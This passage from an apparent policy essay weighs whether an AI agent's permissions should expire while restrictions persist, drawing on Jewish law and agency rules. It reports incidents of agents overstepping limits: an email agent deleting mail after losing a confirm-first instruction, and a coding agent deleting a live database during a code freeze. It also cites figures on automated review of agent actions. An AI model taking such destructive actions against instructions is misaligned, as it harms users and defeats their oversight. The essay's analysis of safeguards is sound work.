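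A 55 percent chance also means that the user probably still agrees. A court applying section 3.09 might well find that thirty days had not by themselves ended the agent's authority. The agent could be entitled to delete the folder and still have good reason to ask first. Similarly, in Jewish law, the tenant of a rented house may presume that the owner searched it for leaven, but must ask him if he is in town. An AI agent can nearly always reach a user who has a phone.

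### Should permissions lapse while restrictions persist?

Some of these rules suggest that an agent could presume a restriction still holds until the user lifts it, but treat a permission as expired unless she renews it. Chazaka generally makes no such distinction, since Rav Huna applied it to both forbidden and permitted meat. But in the passage about the lost get, the Gemara applies another presumption, that an agent carries out his errand, only where doing so makes the ruling stricter.

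The main argument for the asymmetry is that wrongly treating a permission as valid can do more harm than wrongly treating it as expired. If the agent wrongly assumes a permission has expired, the user has to answer a question, but if it wrongly assumes one still holds, she may lose files and not find out for months. People who set a restriction also tend to stop watching, because they think they have dealt with the danger.

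OpenAI's new document has an example of a restriction that persists. A user asks the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. As Clubic describes it, the model asks whether she wants to make an exception and places the order if she does. When she orders cupcakes for her child's class, it should not ask, because the restriction was never meant to cover that. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks users should also be able to set restrictions that take real effort to undo. He also notes a new rule that a model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

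Restrictions can also disappear without anyone lifting them. OpenAI noted in 2025 that when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the system cuts parts of it, and the user may not know which. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that she had told an email agent to confirm with her before acting. By her account, her inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting her email. Presuming that restrictions persist cannot help an agent that has no record of them, so the record has to be stored where condensing the conversation cannot erase it, such as in the product's settings.

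In other cases the agent violates a restriction it has been given. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The freeze was undoubtedly still in force, so a better rule about continuing status would have made no difference. Denying the agent access to the live database would have prevented the deletion.

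The main argument against letting permissions lapse is that asking again interrupts the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give figures from OpenAI's use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. A second AI agent reviewed those 720 instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

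If those seven were the only actions worth stopping, about 1 percent of the interruptions would have been useful. Asking a person every time would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful action did more than about 100 times as much harm as an interruption. For the month-old permission to delete files, asking is worthwhile if a wrongful deletion would do more than about twice as much harm as an interruption. The 1 percent estimate depends on the reviewer, which caught about 90 percent of the overeager actions in a test set of constructed cases. If it also missed a tenth of the real ones, there would have been about eight. OpenAI calls the figures illustrative, and they come from coding, where many requests are routine.

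Frequent permission requests can also make users less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that some people tire of them and switch to Full Access, while others approve commands they do not understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python." Because Python is a general-purpose programming language, such a rule permits almost anything, including deleting files. A user asked to renew a permission every day may end up granting a much broader one.

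These findings count more heavily against asking about every action than against an expiry date. If an agent takes 720 actions in a month under one permission, a monthly renewal requires only one question. A permission that expires at midnight can still leave a long task unfinished until morning, but the agent could reduce this problem by asking for renewal before starting the task.

Restrictions can become outdated too. A user who says "don't touch the backups" while she is moving to a new computer may forget to lift the restriction, and her storage may fill up until new backups fail. An instruction can also be both a permission and a restriction. "Delete anything older than a year" permits some deletions and implicitly rules out others, so if permissions expired and restrictions didn't, only half of the instruction would expire.

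A better dividing line is whether the user can undo the action, since this keeps most of the protection while sparing her most of the questions. Permission for actions she can easily reverse could continue until she withdraws it, while permission for permanent deletions or payments could expire after a period she chooses. Restrictions on irreversible actions should persist, and the agent should ask about them when they no longer seem to serve their purpose.

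### Who should have to show a change

The burden of showing a change can fall on whoever is best placed to know about it. Only the user knows that she has changed her mind, so she should have to say so, as long as she has a way to reach every agent acting for her. If the product doesn't give her one, the company that makes it should bear the loss. Otherwise she would be relying on a status she could not check, like the wife whose husband secretly cancelled her get (bill of divorce).

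The agent is better placed than the user to notice changes in the folder. She is not looking at it on March 31, and she cannot warn the agent about a conflict she does not know exists. Before deleting, the agent should therefore check for signs of change that are easy to find, such as recent sharing or a new label. It should also have to show that the permission covers the folder, because it is claiming the right to delete. Jewish law similarly requires proof from whoever wants to take money from the person holding it.

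When the stakes are low, the agent can act and state what it has presumed. In an example that Infobae reports, a model helping someone compare job offers may rely on her earlier preference for predictable hours, as long as it shows her that assumption and lets her correct it. For the folder, the agent could move the drafts to the trash, tell the user that it relied on her permission of March 1, and give the date by which she can restore them. It should ask her and wait for an answer before deleting them permanently.
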